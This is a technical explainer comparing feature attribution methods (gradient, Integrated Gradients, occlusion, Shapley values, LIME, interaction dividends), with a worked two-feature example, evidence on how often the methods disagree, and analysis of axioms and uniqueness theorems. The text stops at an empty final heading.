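# Measures for comparing feature attribution methods from different families

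## What do the different families of attribution methods compute?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. A model here is a rule that maps inputs, called features, to a number. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability of default, and an image classifier turns the brightness of many thousands of pixels into a score for a label such as "dog". An attribution method gives each feature, or each set of features, an attribution score, which is a number for its part in one prediction. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

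Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods using mathematics from several areas, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes. Methods built on the same mathematics form a family. Gradient methods use derivatives. Shapley methods use cooperative game theory, which studies how partners can divide what they earn together. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the original model's outputs around one input and take the scores from the simple model. Interaction methods split the output into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to sets of features. The families usually return different numbers for the same prediction. Comparing them therefore requires a measure (a rule for grading an explanation or a method) that does not simply reward one family's mathematics. Whether a measure favors one family in this way depends on what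 each family computes.

### Absence, and two properties of scores

A feature's contribution can only be measured relative to some alternative. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) liken this to how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Most models need a number in every input slot, so the analyst can't simply leave a feature out and has to choose a baseline, a reference input or replacement value that represents the feature's absence. The baseline may be an all-black image for an image classifier, or a vector of zeros for a text model. Different baselines can give different scores for the same prediction.

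A small model with two features makes the rest easier to follow:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂²

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 3 + 6 = 9 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the difference to attribute is 9.

Many methods also need the model's output when some features are present and others absent. A value function v(S) gives this output for a set S of present features. The simplest value function keeps the features in S at their actual values and sets the others to the baseline. In the example, this gives v(∅) = 0, v({x₁}) = f(1, 0) = 3, v({x₂}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({x₁, x₂}) = f(1, 1) = 9. x₂ has no effect on its own because both terms of the model contain x₁.

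Sarpong and Commey describe two other value functions in use. The marginal one fills in the absent features with values drawn from a reference dataset, and the conditional one averages the model's output over the cases that match the input on the features in S. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. With only x₁ = 1 present, the marginal rule averages f(1, 0) = 3 and f(1, 1) = 9 to get 6. The conditional rule gives 9, since x₂ is always 1 when x₁ is. The single baseline gives 3, so the same set in the same model has a different value under each rule. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define their widely used SHAP scores with the conditional rule, but often approximate it by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal rule. The calculations below all use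 the single baseline (0, 0).

Completeness is one of two properties of attribution scores that come up throughout the literature. It means that the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, which here is 9 − 0 = 9. Completeness doesn't determine how this change is divided between the features, so (9, 0), (0, 9) and (100, −91) are all complete.

An attribution method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. An analyst can therefore explain the two terms of 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² separately and add the scores.

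### Derivatives at a point and along a path

The simplest gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to explain neural networks that classify images. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A neural network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. Their size indicates which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. The paper's maps use only the absolute value of the derivative. The signed derivative also shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

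For the example:

- ∂f/∂x₁ = 3 + 6x₂², which is 9 at (1, 1)
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 12x₁x₂, which is 12 at (1, 1)

The gradient is (9, 12), which ranks x₂ first. This ranking is correct for small changes: raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 lifts the output from 9 to about 9.12, while the same step in x₁ lifts it to 9.09. The calculation uses no baseline, and the scores are rates of change, not shares of the 9 units.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why this is useful with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital if it goes into x₂. But if the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000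 into x₂, then x₁ contributes $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000. The two rankings are opposite, but both are correct. Ancona and colleagues call scores that measure the rate of change local and scores that measure contributions global.

Multiplying a feature's gradient by its value gives its exact contribution in a linear model, but not in a curved one, where the slope changes between zero and the input. Both features equal 1 in the running example, so gradient times input gives (9, 12), the same as the gradient alone. These numbers add up to 21, more than twice the change in output they should account for. The sum is too large because the term 6x₁x₂² is steep at (1, 1) but almost flat near the baseline, and the method uses only the slope at (1, 1).

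A derivative at one point can also be too small. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of a model with one feature whose output rises in step with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. At the input itself the function is flat, the gradient is 0, and the only feature in the model gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

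IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat case, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

In the running example the line consists of the points (α, α), and both distances are 1:

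- x₁: the derivative on the line is 3 + 6α², and its integral from 0 to 1 is 3 + 2 = 5
- x₂: the derivative on the line is 12α², and its integral from 0 to 1 is 4

The scores (5, 4) add up to 9. Completeness holds for Integrated Gradients in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method measures how much each feature contributes to the total change when all features move together from baseline to input at the same relative pace. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

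### Removing features one at a time or in every order

Occlusion needs no derivatives. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the drop in the output:

Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline)

Removing x₁ lowers the output from 9 to f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 9. Removing x₂ lowers it from 9 to f(1, 0) = 3, a drop of 6. The occlusion scores (9, 6) add up to 15 because removing either feature eliminates the term 6x₁x₂², so its 6 units are counted twice. Each score correctly measures how much the output drops when that one feature is removed, so occlusion fails only if the scores are meant to divide the total between the features.

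The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, avoids the double counting by looking at a feature's effect in every possible company. Occlusion can be placed at the edge of the Shapley family, since it uses just one of the comparisons that the Shapley value averages. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

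where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. The difference in the last brackets is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction in front is the probability that, with the features arriving in random order, exactly the members of S have come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds on arrival.

With two features there are two orders. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 3 − 0 = 3, and x₂ then contributes 9 − 3 = 6. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0, and x₁ then contributes 9. The average contribution is (3 + 9)/2 = 6 for x₁ and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for x₂. These scores add up to 9 because the contributions in each order do.

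Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that, the values have to be estimated. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator introduced by Lundberg and Lee, uses a sample of the sets.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and linearity, but they can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input, so only x₁ affects the output. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed to their input values. Although Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated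 Gradients, they call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

### Fitting a simpler model

LIME, the best-known surrogate method, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* The idea is that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and yet simple enough in the neighbourhood of one input. LIME first makes altered copies of the input by switching some features off, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. A mask z records each copy, with zᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME then runs the original model on every copy and fits a linear model g to the results, with more weight on copies that are closer to the original. In its plain form, with an intercept, it minimises

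Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = c + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

Here f(z) is the original model's output on the altered copy and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features with non-zero coefficients, so that a person can understand the explanation quickly.

The running example has four masks. Let the weight halve with every missing feature: 1 with both present, 1/2 with one present, 1/4 with none. The fit has to approximate these values:

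| Features present | Weight | f | Fitted g |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 9 | 25/3 |
| x₁ only | 1/2 | 3 | 13/3 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| none | 1/4 | 0 | −8/3 |

Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero gives three equations:

- for the intercept: 2.25c + 1.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ = 10.5
- for a₁: 1.5c + 1.5a₁ + a₂ = 10.5
- for a₂: 1.5c + a₁ + 1.5a₂ = 9

Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the one for a₁ gives a₁ − a₂ = 3, and solving the system gives a₁ = 7, a₂ = 4 and c = −8/3. The LIME scores are (7, 4), which sum to 11. Adding the intercept gives the fitted model's output, 25/3 (about 8.3), at the input where the real output is 9. The two outputs differ because a flat surface cannot pass through all four points, so the fit spreads the error over them.

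The coefficients depend heavily on the settings. For the same model and input, the fit gives (6, 3) with equal weights on the four masks, and (5.4, 2.4) with the original weights but no intercept, which is how Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for tabular data, shows that when the original model is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's derivatives. It also shows that changing one of the method's parameters can even make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

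### Scores for sets of features

All the methods so far return one number per feature, and all of them have to put the 6 units of the term 6x₁x₂² somewhere, although neither feature produces them alone. An interaction explanation gives scores to sets of features as well as to single features, so it can report these units as a joint effect. The standard decomposition uses Harsanyi dividends, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. In the notation of *shapiq* (2024), a software library for computing such scores, the dividend of a set S is

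Φ(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − t) × v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and s and t are the sizes of S and T. The alternating signs remove whatever the smaller sets already explain. For the example:

- Φ({x₁}) = v({x₁}) − v(∅) = 3 − 0 = 3
- Φ({x₂}) = v({x₂}) − v(∅) = 0 − 0 = 0
- Φ({x₁, x₂}) = v({x₁, x₂}) − v({x₁}) − v({x₂}) + v(∅) = 9 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 6

The dividends 3, 0 and 6 match the two terms of the model. For any set of present features, the dividends inside the set add up to the model's output on that set, and no other scores have this property. The output is therefore 3 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 9 for both. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) applies the same formula to image classifiers, where a dividend might belong to three regions of a photograph of a motorbike and affects the output only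 while all three are visible.

The number of dividends needed for this exactness grows from three for two features to more than a million for 20. A person can read an explanation that long only if nearly all of the dividends are close to zero.

Dividends also make it easier to see how single-feature methods treat joint effects. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier that recognises study rooms. A book in the picture adds 3 to the score, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the joint 2. Occlusion gives the book 3 plus the full 2, and would also give the full 2 to the desk and to the lamp, so it counts the joint effect three times. The Shapley value always splits a joint effect equally among the features involved. Belahcen and Mussard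 (2026) object to this in *Aumann-SHAP* because one feature may start an interaction while another only benefits from it later. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, splits the 6 units in the running example unequally, giving 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, because x₂ is squared in the term.

### One prediction, several rankings

The scores for f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1) are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the scores measure |
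|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9 | 12 | 21 | Rate of change at the input |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 12 | 21 | Rate of change times the feature's value |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 4 | 9 | Change collected on the line from the baseline |
| Occlusion | 9 | 6 | 15 | Drop when one feature goes missing |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 9 | Average gain over all orders of arrival |
| LIME | 7 | 4 | 11 | Slopes of the best-fitting linear model |
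| Harsanyi dividends | 3 | 0 | 9, with 6 for the pair | Separate and joint effects |

The gradient and gradient times input, which give the same scores here, rank x₂ first. Every other method that scores single features ranks x₁ first, with scores ranging from 5 against 4 to 6 against 3. Someone who saw only the gradient could easily conclude that the prediction depends mainly on x₂, which has no effect unless x₁ is present. All the scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a user who does not know what each one measures will read them all as "importance".

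### How often methods disagree in practice

Attribution methods can disagree on real models as well as toy ones. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* with interviews, computations and a user study. They first interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and financial services, all of whom used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement between them.

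The interviewees also said they judge disagreement by which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each one pushes the prediction up or down. One of them recalled a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy had a positive score in one explanation and a negative score in another. The size of the scores hardly mattered to them because 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, which the table above supports.

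Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them look at the k features with the largest scores in each of two explanations:

- feature agreement is the share of the top k that the explanations have in common
- rank agreement is the share that also has the same position in both
- sign agreement is the share that also has the same sign in both
- signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign

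The other two measures use a set of features that the user picks. Rank correlation compares the two orderings, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. In the running example with k = 2, the gradient and the Shapley value have a feature agreement and a sign agreement of 1 but a rank agreement of 0. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree perfectly on all six measures, despite scores of (5, 4) and (6, 3), because the measures compare only the properties that the data scientists care about, not the exact scores.

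The computations covered six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with added noise. The four datasets were COMPAS, with seven features on each of 4,937 criminal defendants; German Credit, with twenty features on each of 1,000 loan applicants; AG_News, which contains sentences from news articles; and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. Only LIME and KernelSHAP were used on the trees, because trees have no gradients.

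On COMPAS, with a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant, so for some people the two methods ordered the features in roughly opposite ways. Feature agreement looked better, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two sets of five out of seven always share at least three, so this measure could not have fallen below 0.6.

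Among the gradient methods, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between methods from different pairs was consistently weaker. The two pairs match the distinction Ancona and colleagues drew between methods that measure rates and methods that measure contributions. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from methods measuring different quantities, even within a single family.

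Agreement was lower on text. On AG_News, with k = 11 (about a quarter of the words in an average sentence), rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both explanations. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. Low rank agreement is more likely in a long list than in a short one, because one misplaced word can shift all those below it. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat milder disagreement with measures that count near misses.

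On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001, or essentially none. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. The photograph results therefore do not allow a comparison between the gradient methods and the other two, and the difference between the two correlations may be due as much to the size of the units scored as to the methods.

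In the user study, 25 participants, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. The researchers had selected these pairs for strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons often had little to do with the explanations they saw. A third concerned a method's theory or how new the method was, another third concerned which explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

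Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements in their daily work. This figure is based on only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way of deciding. Only two proposed scoring the competing explanations by how well they match the model.

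## Why has theory mostly judged methods within one family?

Theorists usually judge attribution methods with axioms, properties that a good method should have, such as completeness and linearity. A method that satisfies an axiom does so on every dataset, so nobody has to run an experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or unnatural test inputs. However, most axioms come from the mathematics of one family, and they often have a different meaning, or none, when applied to other families.

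### The axioms describe different objects

The Shapley axioms describe a value function v, so they deal only with the outputs for sets of present features. The usual list has four:

- efficiency, which is completeness stated for v
- symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same score
- dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives 0
- linearity, applied to weighted sums of value functions

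The axioms for Integrated Gradients have similar names but describe a differentiable function f. Their symmetry axiom applies to two features if swapping them doesn't change f and they have the same value as each other in the input and in the baseline.

The models 6x₁x₂² and 6x₁²x₂ both output 6 at the input (1, 1) and 0 when either feature is set to its value in the baseline (0, 0). They therefore have the same value function, and the Shapley value is (3, 3) for both. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 4) for the first model and (4, 2) for the second. These scores violate the Shapley version of symmetry, because the two features add the same amount to every set, but they satisfy the version for functions, because swapping the features turns one model into the other.

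The need for derivatives also limits which models an axiom can cover. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features, with the same input and baseline. Integrated Gradients has no value here because x₁ = x₂ all along the straight line between them, and the function has no partial derivatives at those points. The Shapley value needs only four outputs and gives each feature 1/2.

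*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that a Shapley axiom can also hold for v and fail for the model itself. Its example is the model y², which ignores the other feature, x. In the data, x and y are both 5 in one very rare case. Otherwise x is 1, and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The example explains the rare case with the conditional value function. When neither feature is known, the average output is about 2.5. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 fixes the output at 25. Each feature therefore adds 22.5 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives last, so both get a Shapley value of 11.25. The dummy axiom holds for v, because x does change v. But x gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, which could mislead an auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used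 only three of its ten features, the conditional rule likewise gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while the single baseline gave them 0.

Conservation axioms describe the layers of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT start from the network's output and pass it back layer by layer until it reaches the input features. Ancona and colleagues showed that common versions of both amount to gradient calculations with a modified derivative at each nonlinear unit, which places them close to the gradient family. Conservation requires each layer to pass on the same total that it received. But many different networks can compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues built two from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0:

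- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT's original rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B. Both pairs add up to 1, so both satisfy conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require implementation invariance, meaning equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Their own method meets this requirement, giving (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Every method that uses only the model's outputs, including exact Shapley values, also meets it, so the axiom is most useful for distinguishing between methods that use the network's internals.

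Theory about LIME deals mainly with random sampling. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) prove that the coefficients for an image settle around fixed limits as the number of altered copies grows. The number of copies their proof requires contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as it differs more from the original. At LIME's default of ν = 0.25, this factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. The bound is very loose, since LIME's default of 1,000 copies came close to the limits in their examples. Exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients involve no random sampling, so a result of this kind cannot be used to compare them with LIME.

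### The scores have different units

Suppose a loan model uses income in dollars and age in years. Its gradient has one component in output per dollar and another in output per year. Adding them makes no sense, so a gradient can't be expected to satisfy completeness. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores are shares of a change in output, so they all have the output's unit, and it is natural to ask whether they add up to that change.

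Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a related axiom, affine scale invariance, under which a feature's score should not depend on its unit or zero point. The gradient violates this axiom. For example, if a model's output rises by 9 for each degree Celsius, it rises by 5 for each degree Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value satisfy the axiom, as long as the analyst converts the baseline too. The violation is hardly a fault in the gradient, since the effect of one more degree should depend on whether the degree is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

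A LIME score is a coefficient in a fitted model, so the obvious test is how well that model fits. For the running example f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂², the coefficients (7, 4) give the best fit under the chosen weights, although they add up to 11 instead of 9. The Shapley values (6, 3) add up to 9 but fit worse under those weights.

The axioms are also harder to apply to scores for sets of features. In the running example, the Harsanyi dividends (3 and 0 for the single features, 6 for the pair) satisfy completeness only if the pair's score is counted. Symmetry and dummy also need new definitions for sets, and these again come from the existing families. Sarpong and Commey describe two such interaction methods. The Shapley-Taylor index extends the Shapley axioms, while Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives to extend the axioms of Integrated Gradients.

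### Each set of axioms leads back to its own method

Many axiom systems lead to a uniqueness theorem, a proof that exactly one method satisfies all the axioms. Shapley proved one for the four axioms above. The proof splits a value function into simple parts, each equal to a fixed amount when every member of some set is present and zero otherwise. By the dummy axiom, features outside the set get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members of the set share the amount equally. By linearity, the attributions for the parts add up to the attribution for the whole function. In the running example, the 3 units from x₁ alone give (3, 0) and the 6 joint units give (3, 3), for a total of (6, 3).

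Accepting the four axioms therefore means accepting an equal division of joint effects, which Integrated Gradients does not make. Other lists of axioms may be no more neutral. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) derives the Shapley value from efficiency, monotonicity and missingness, but all three also describe the value function v. The theorem does not help researchers choose v either. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" in practice because researchers use many value functions that produce very different scores.

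Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces the method's theoretical appeal to three claims: it satisfies its axioms, other methods fail at least one of them, and only path methods can satisfy them all. A path method adds up derivatives along a route from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients uses a straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim, and give new theorems to replace it.

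One of these theorems covers both families. It combines completeness, linearity and dummy with non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. For smooth models, the only methods that satisfy all four are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Integrated Gradients uses one such path. With n features, the Shapley value averages over n! such paths, one for each order of changing the features one at a time.

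Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then single out Integrated Gradients by adding symmetry and affine scale invariance and considering only methods with a single path. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists both properties for the single-baseline Shapley value too, so the restriction to one path, rather than the added axioms, rules out the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that one path takes less computation, which doesn't bear on which method's scores are right.

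Two axioms do separate the methods:

- Demand monotonicity applies when the output never falls as a feature rises. Raising that feature must then not lower its score. Take min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 1 and baseline (0, 0). When x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, its Integrated Gradients score drops from 0.9 to 0, because x₂ has become the smaller number. Its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.
- Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The scores must then be proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives (9, 18), as required. The Shapley value gives (10, 17).

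The choice of axiom therefore determines which method is judged better. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes proportionality as desirable in computer vision, which suggests that the right axiom depends on the application. Uniqueness theorems cannot justify that choice, because the reason for it comes from outside the theory.

### What an axiom matrix can settle

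Sarpong and Commey write that the axiom structure across families "remains fragmented". None of the ten earlier surveys they compared has a table of methods against axioms, so they made one. It has 27 rows: five Shapley methods, five path methods, eleven gradient and backpropagation methods, four perturbation methods (including LIME and occlusion), and two borderline cases that do not score the features of a single prediction. Integrated Hessians is the only method in the table that scores sets of features.

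Four of the nine columns are completeness, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. The others are:

- sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score
- sensitivity (b): a feature that the model does not use gets 0
- consistency: if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one model as in another, its score is at least as high
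- monotonicity, which is closely related to consistency
- continuity: the scores do not jump when the input changes slightly

A tick means that a method satisfies the axiom, and a blank means that in general it does not. A conditional mark means that the answer depends on something else, such as the network's architecture, the propagation rule or the number of samples. Without the borderline cases, the matrix has 113 ticks, 36 conditional marks and 76 blanks. For some of the methods discussed so far, the count is:

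| Method | Ticks | Conditional | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 5 |

This is not a ranking. No method outside the Shapley family has a mark for consistency or monotonicity, and these two columns account for 42 of the 76 blanks. Consistency compares how much a feature adds to sets of other features. Integrated Gradients fails it on 6x₁x₂² and 6x₁²x₂, where each feature adds the same amount to any given set in both models but receives a different score in each. If the axiom compared derivatives instead, Integrated Gradients would pass, since a derivative that is higher all along the line from baseline to input gives a higher score to a feature that has increased from its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an axiom called symmetric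 monotonicity to single out Integrated Gradients.

Several other cells are open to question. The matrix lists GradientSHAP under Shapley methods and Expected Gradients under path methods, although the survey gives both the same formula. Yet GradientSHAP has conditional marks for consistency and continuity, while Expected Gradients has a blank for consistency and a tick for continuity. LIME has a tick for sensitivity (a), but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LIME doesn't guarantee this property, because all the altered copies of the input may lie where the model is flat. The plain gradient has a blank for symmetry, but if swapping two features leaves a model unchanged, its derivatives with respect to them are equal wherever the features have equal values. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that the entries reflect their own reading and include borderline judgments.

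Even a matrix without errors would not settle most of the comparison. The exact Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both have ticks in six of the nine columns, but they give (6, 3) and (5, 4) for the running example. The columns also overlap, since completeness implies sensitivity (a). A poor method can earn many ticks. Suppose an analyst always adds x₂ first and x₁ last, and scores each feature by how much the output changes when it is added. This gives (9, 0), while the opposite order gives (3, 6). Either rule satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance, consistency and both forms of sensitivity, which is more than LIME's four ticks. Among the axioms about how credit is divided, each rule fails only symmetry. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

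### Theorems that connect two families

Some early work did cover more than one family. Ancona and colleagues used a measure called Sensitivity-n to score both gradient methods and occlusion, and other researchers proposed frameworks that cover many methods. There are also a few mathematical results about particular pairs of methods, all of which hold only under narrow conditions.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) note that researchers often study perturbation-based and gradient-based methods independently. They connect SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. SmoothGrad averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on such copies. If the noise is normally distributed and independent across features, each slope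 of the linear fit is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. By Stein's lemma, this equals the average derivative, so the two methods have the same expected scores.

In the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give 3 + 6 × 1.25 = 10.5 for x₁ and 12 for x₂. They rank x₂ first, as the gradient does, whereas ordinary LIME ranked x₁ first, with scores of (7, 4). The theorem thus applies to a version of LIME that measures a rate of change near the input, not to the usual version, which measures the effect of switching features off. C-LIME also drops the distance weights, the limit on the number of features and the step that sorts continuous values into bins. The two methods' scores are equal only if both use the same normal distribution, and then only on average or with very many samples. Agarwal and colleagues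 found that SmoothGrad needs fewer samples than C-LIME to get close to its expected scores.

Garreau and Mardaoui connect LIME with Integrated Gradients. LIME switches off a patch of an image by replacing its pixels, for example with the patch's average colour. For a linear model, the limit of a patch's LIME coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its actual and replacement values. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel this same product if the replacement image is the baseline, so its scores within a patch add up to the limit of the patch's LIME coefficient.

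For curved models, the evidence for the link comes from experiments. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring patches from each method on 1,000 images per dataset, measuring overlap as the number of shared patches divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, which classified only 35% of small images correctly, and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, two widely used image classifiers. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists typically share two or three of their five patches. This is well above the 0.05 expected by chance, but too low for one method to replace the other. The scores also differed considerably. The link disappears for random forests, whose output changes only in jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients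 gives every pixel a score of 0.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare gradients and LIME with attention weights, which set how much each word counts when a language model combines the words of a text. They derive formulas for all three in a small text classifier. With a single set of attention weights, the LIME score of a word is approximately

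1.5 × (αw − α′w′)

where α is the word's attention weight and w is what the word's representation contributes after the final layer. α′ and w′ are the same quantities for the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. A word with α = 0.4 and w = −2 gets a score of −1.2 if the placeholder contributes nothing. The word lowers the output, which its positive attention weight does not reveal. The gradient also takes the final layer into account, and has a further term for how a change in the word would shift the attention.

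These formulas apply to a network with one attention layer and no further nonlinear units. The LIME formula also assumes a long text without repeated words and many altered copies of that text. It still matched LIME's output well on reviews with some repetition. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights alone, but they do not rank gradients against LIME.

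## Can all the families be written in one mathematical form?

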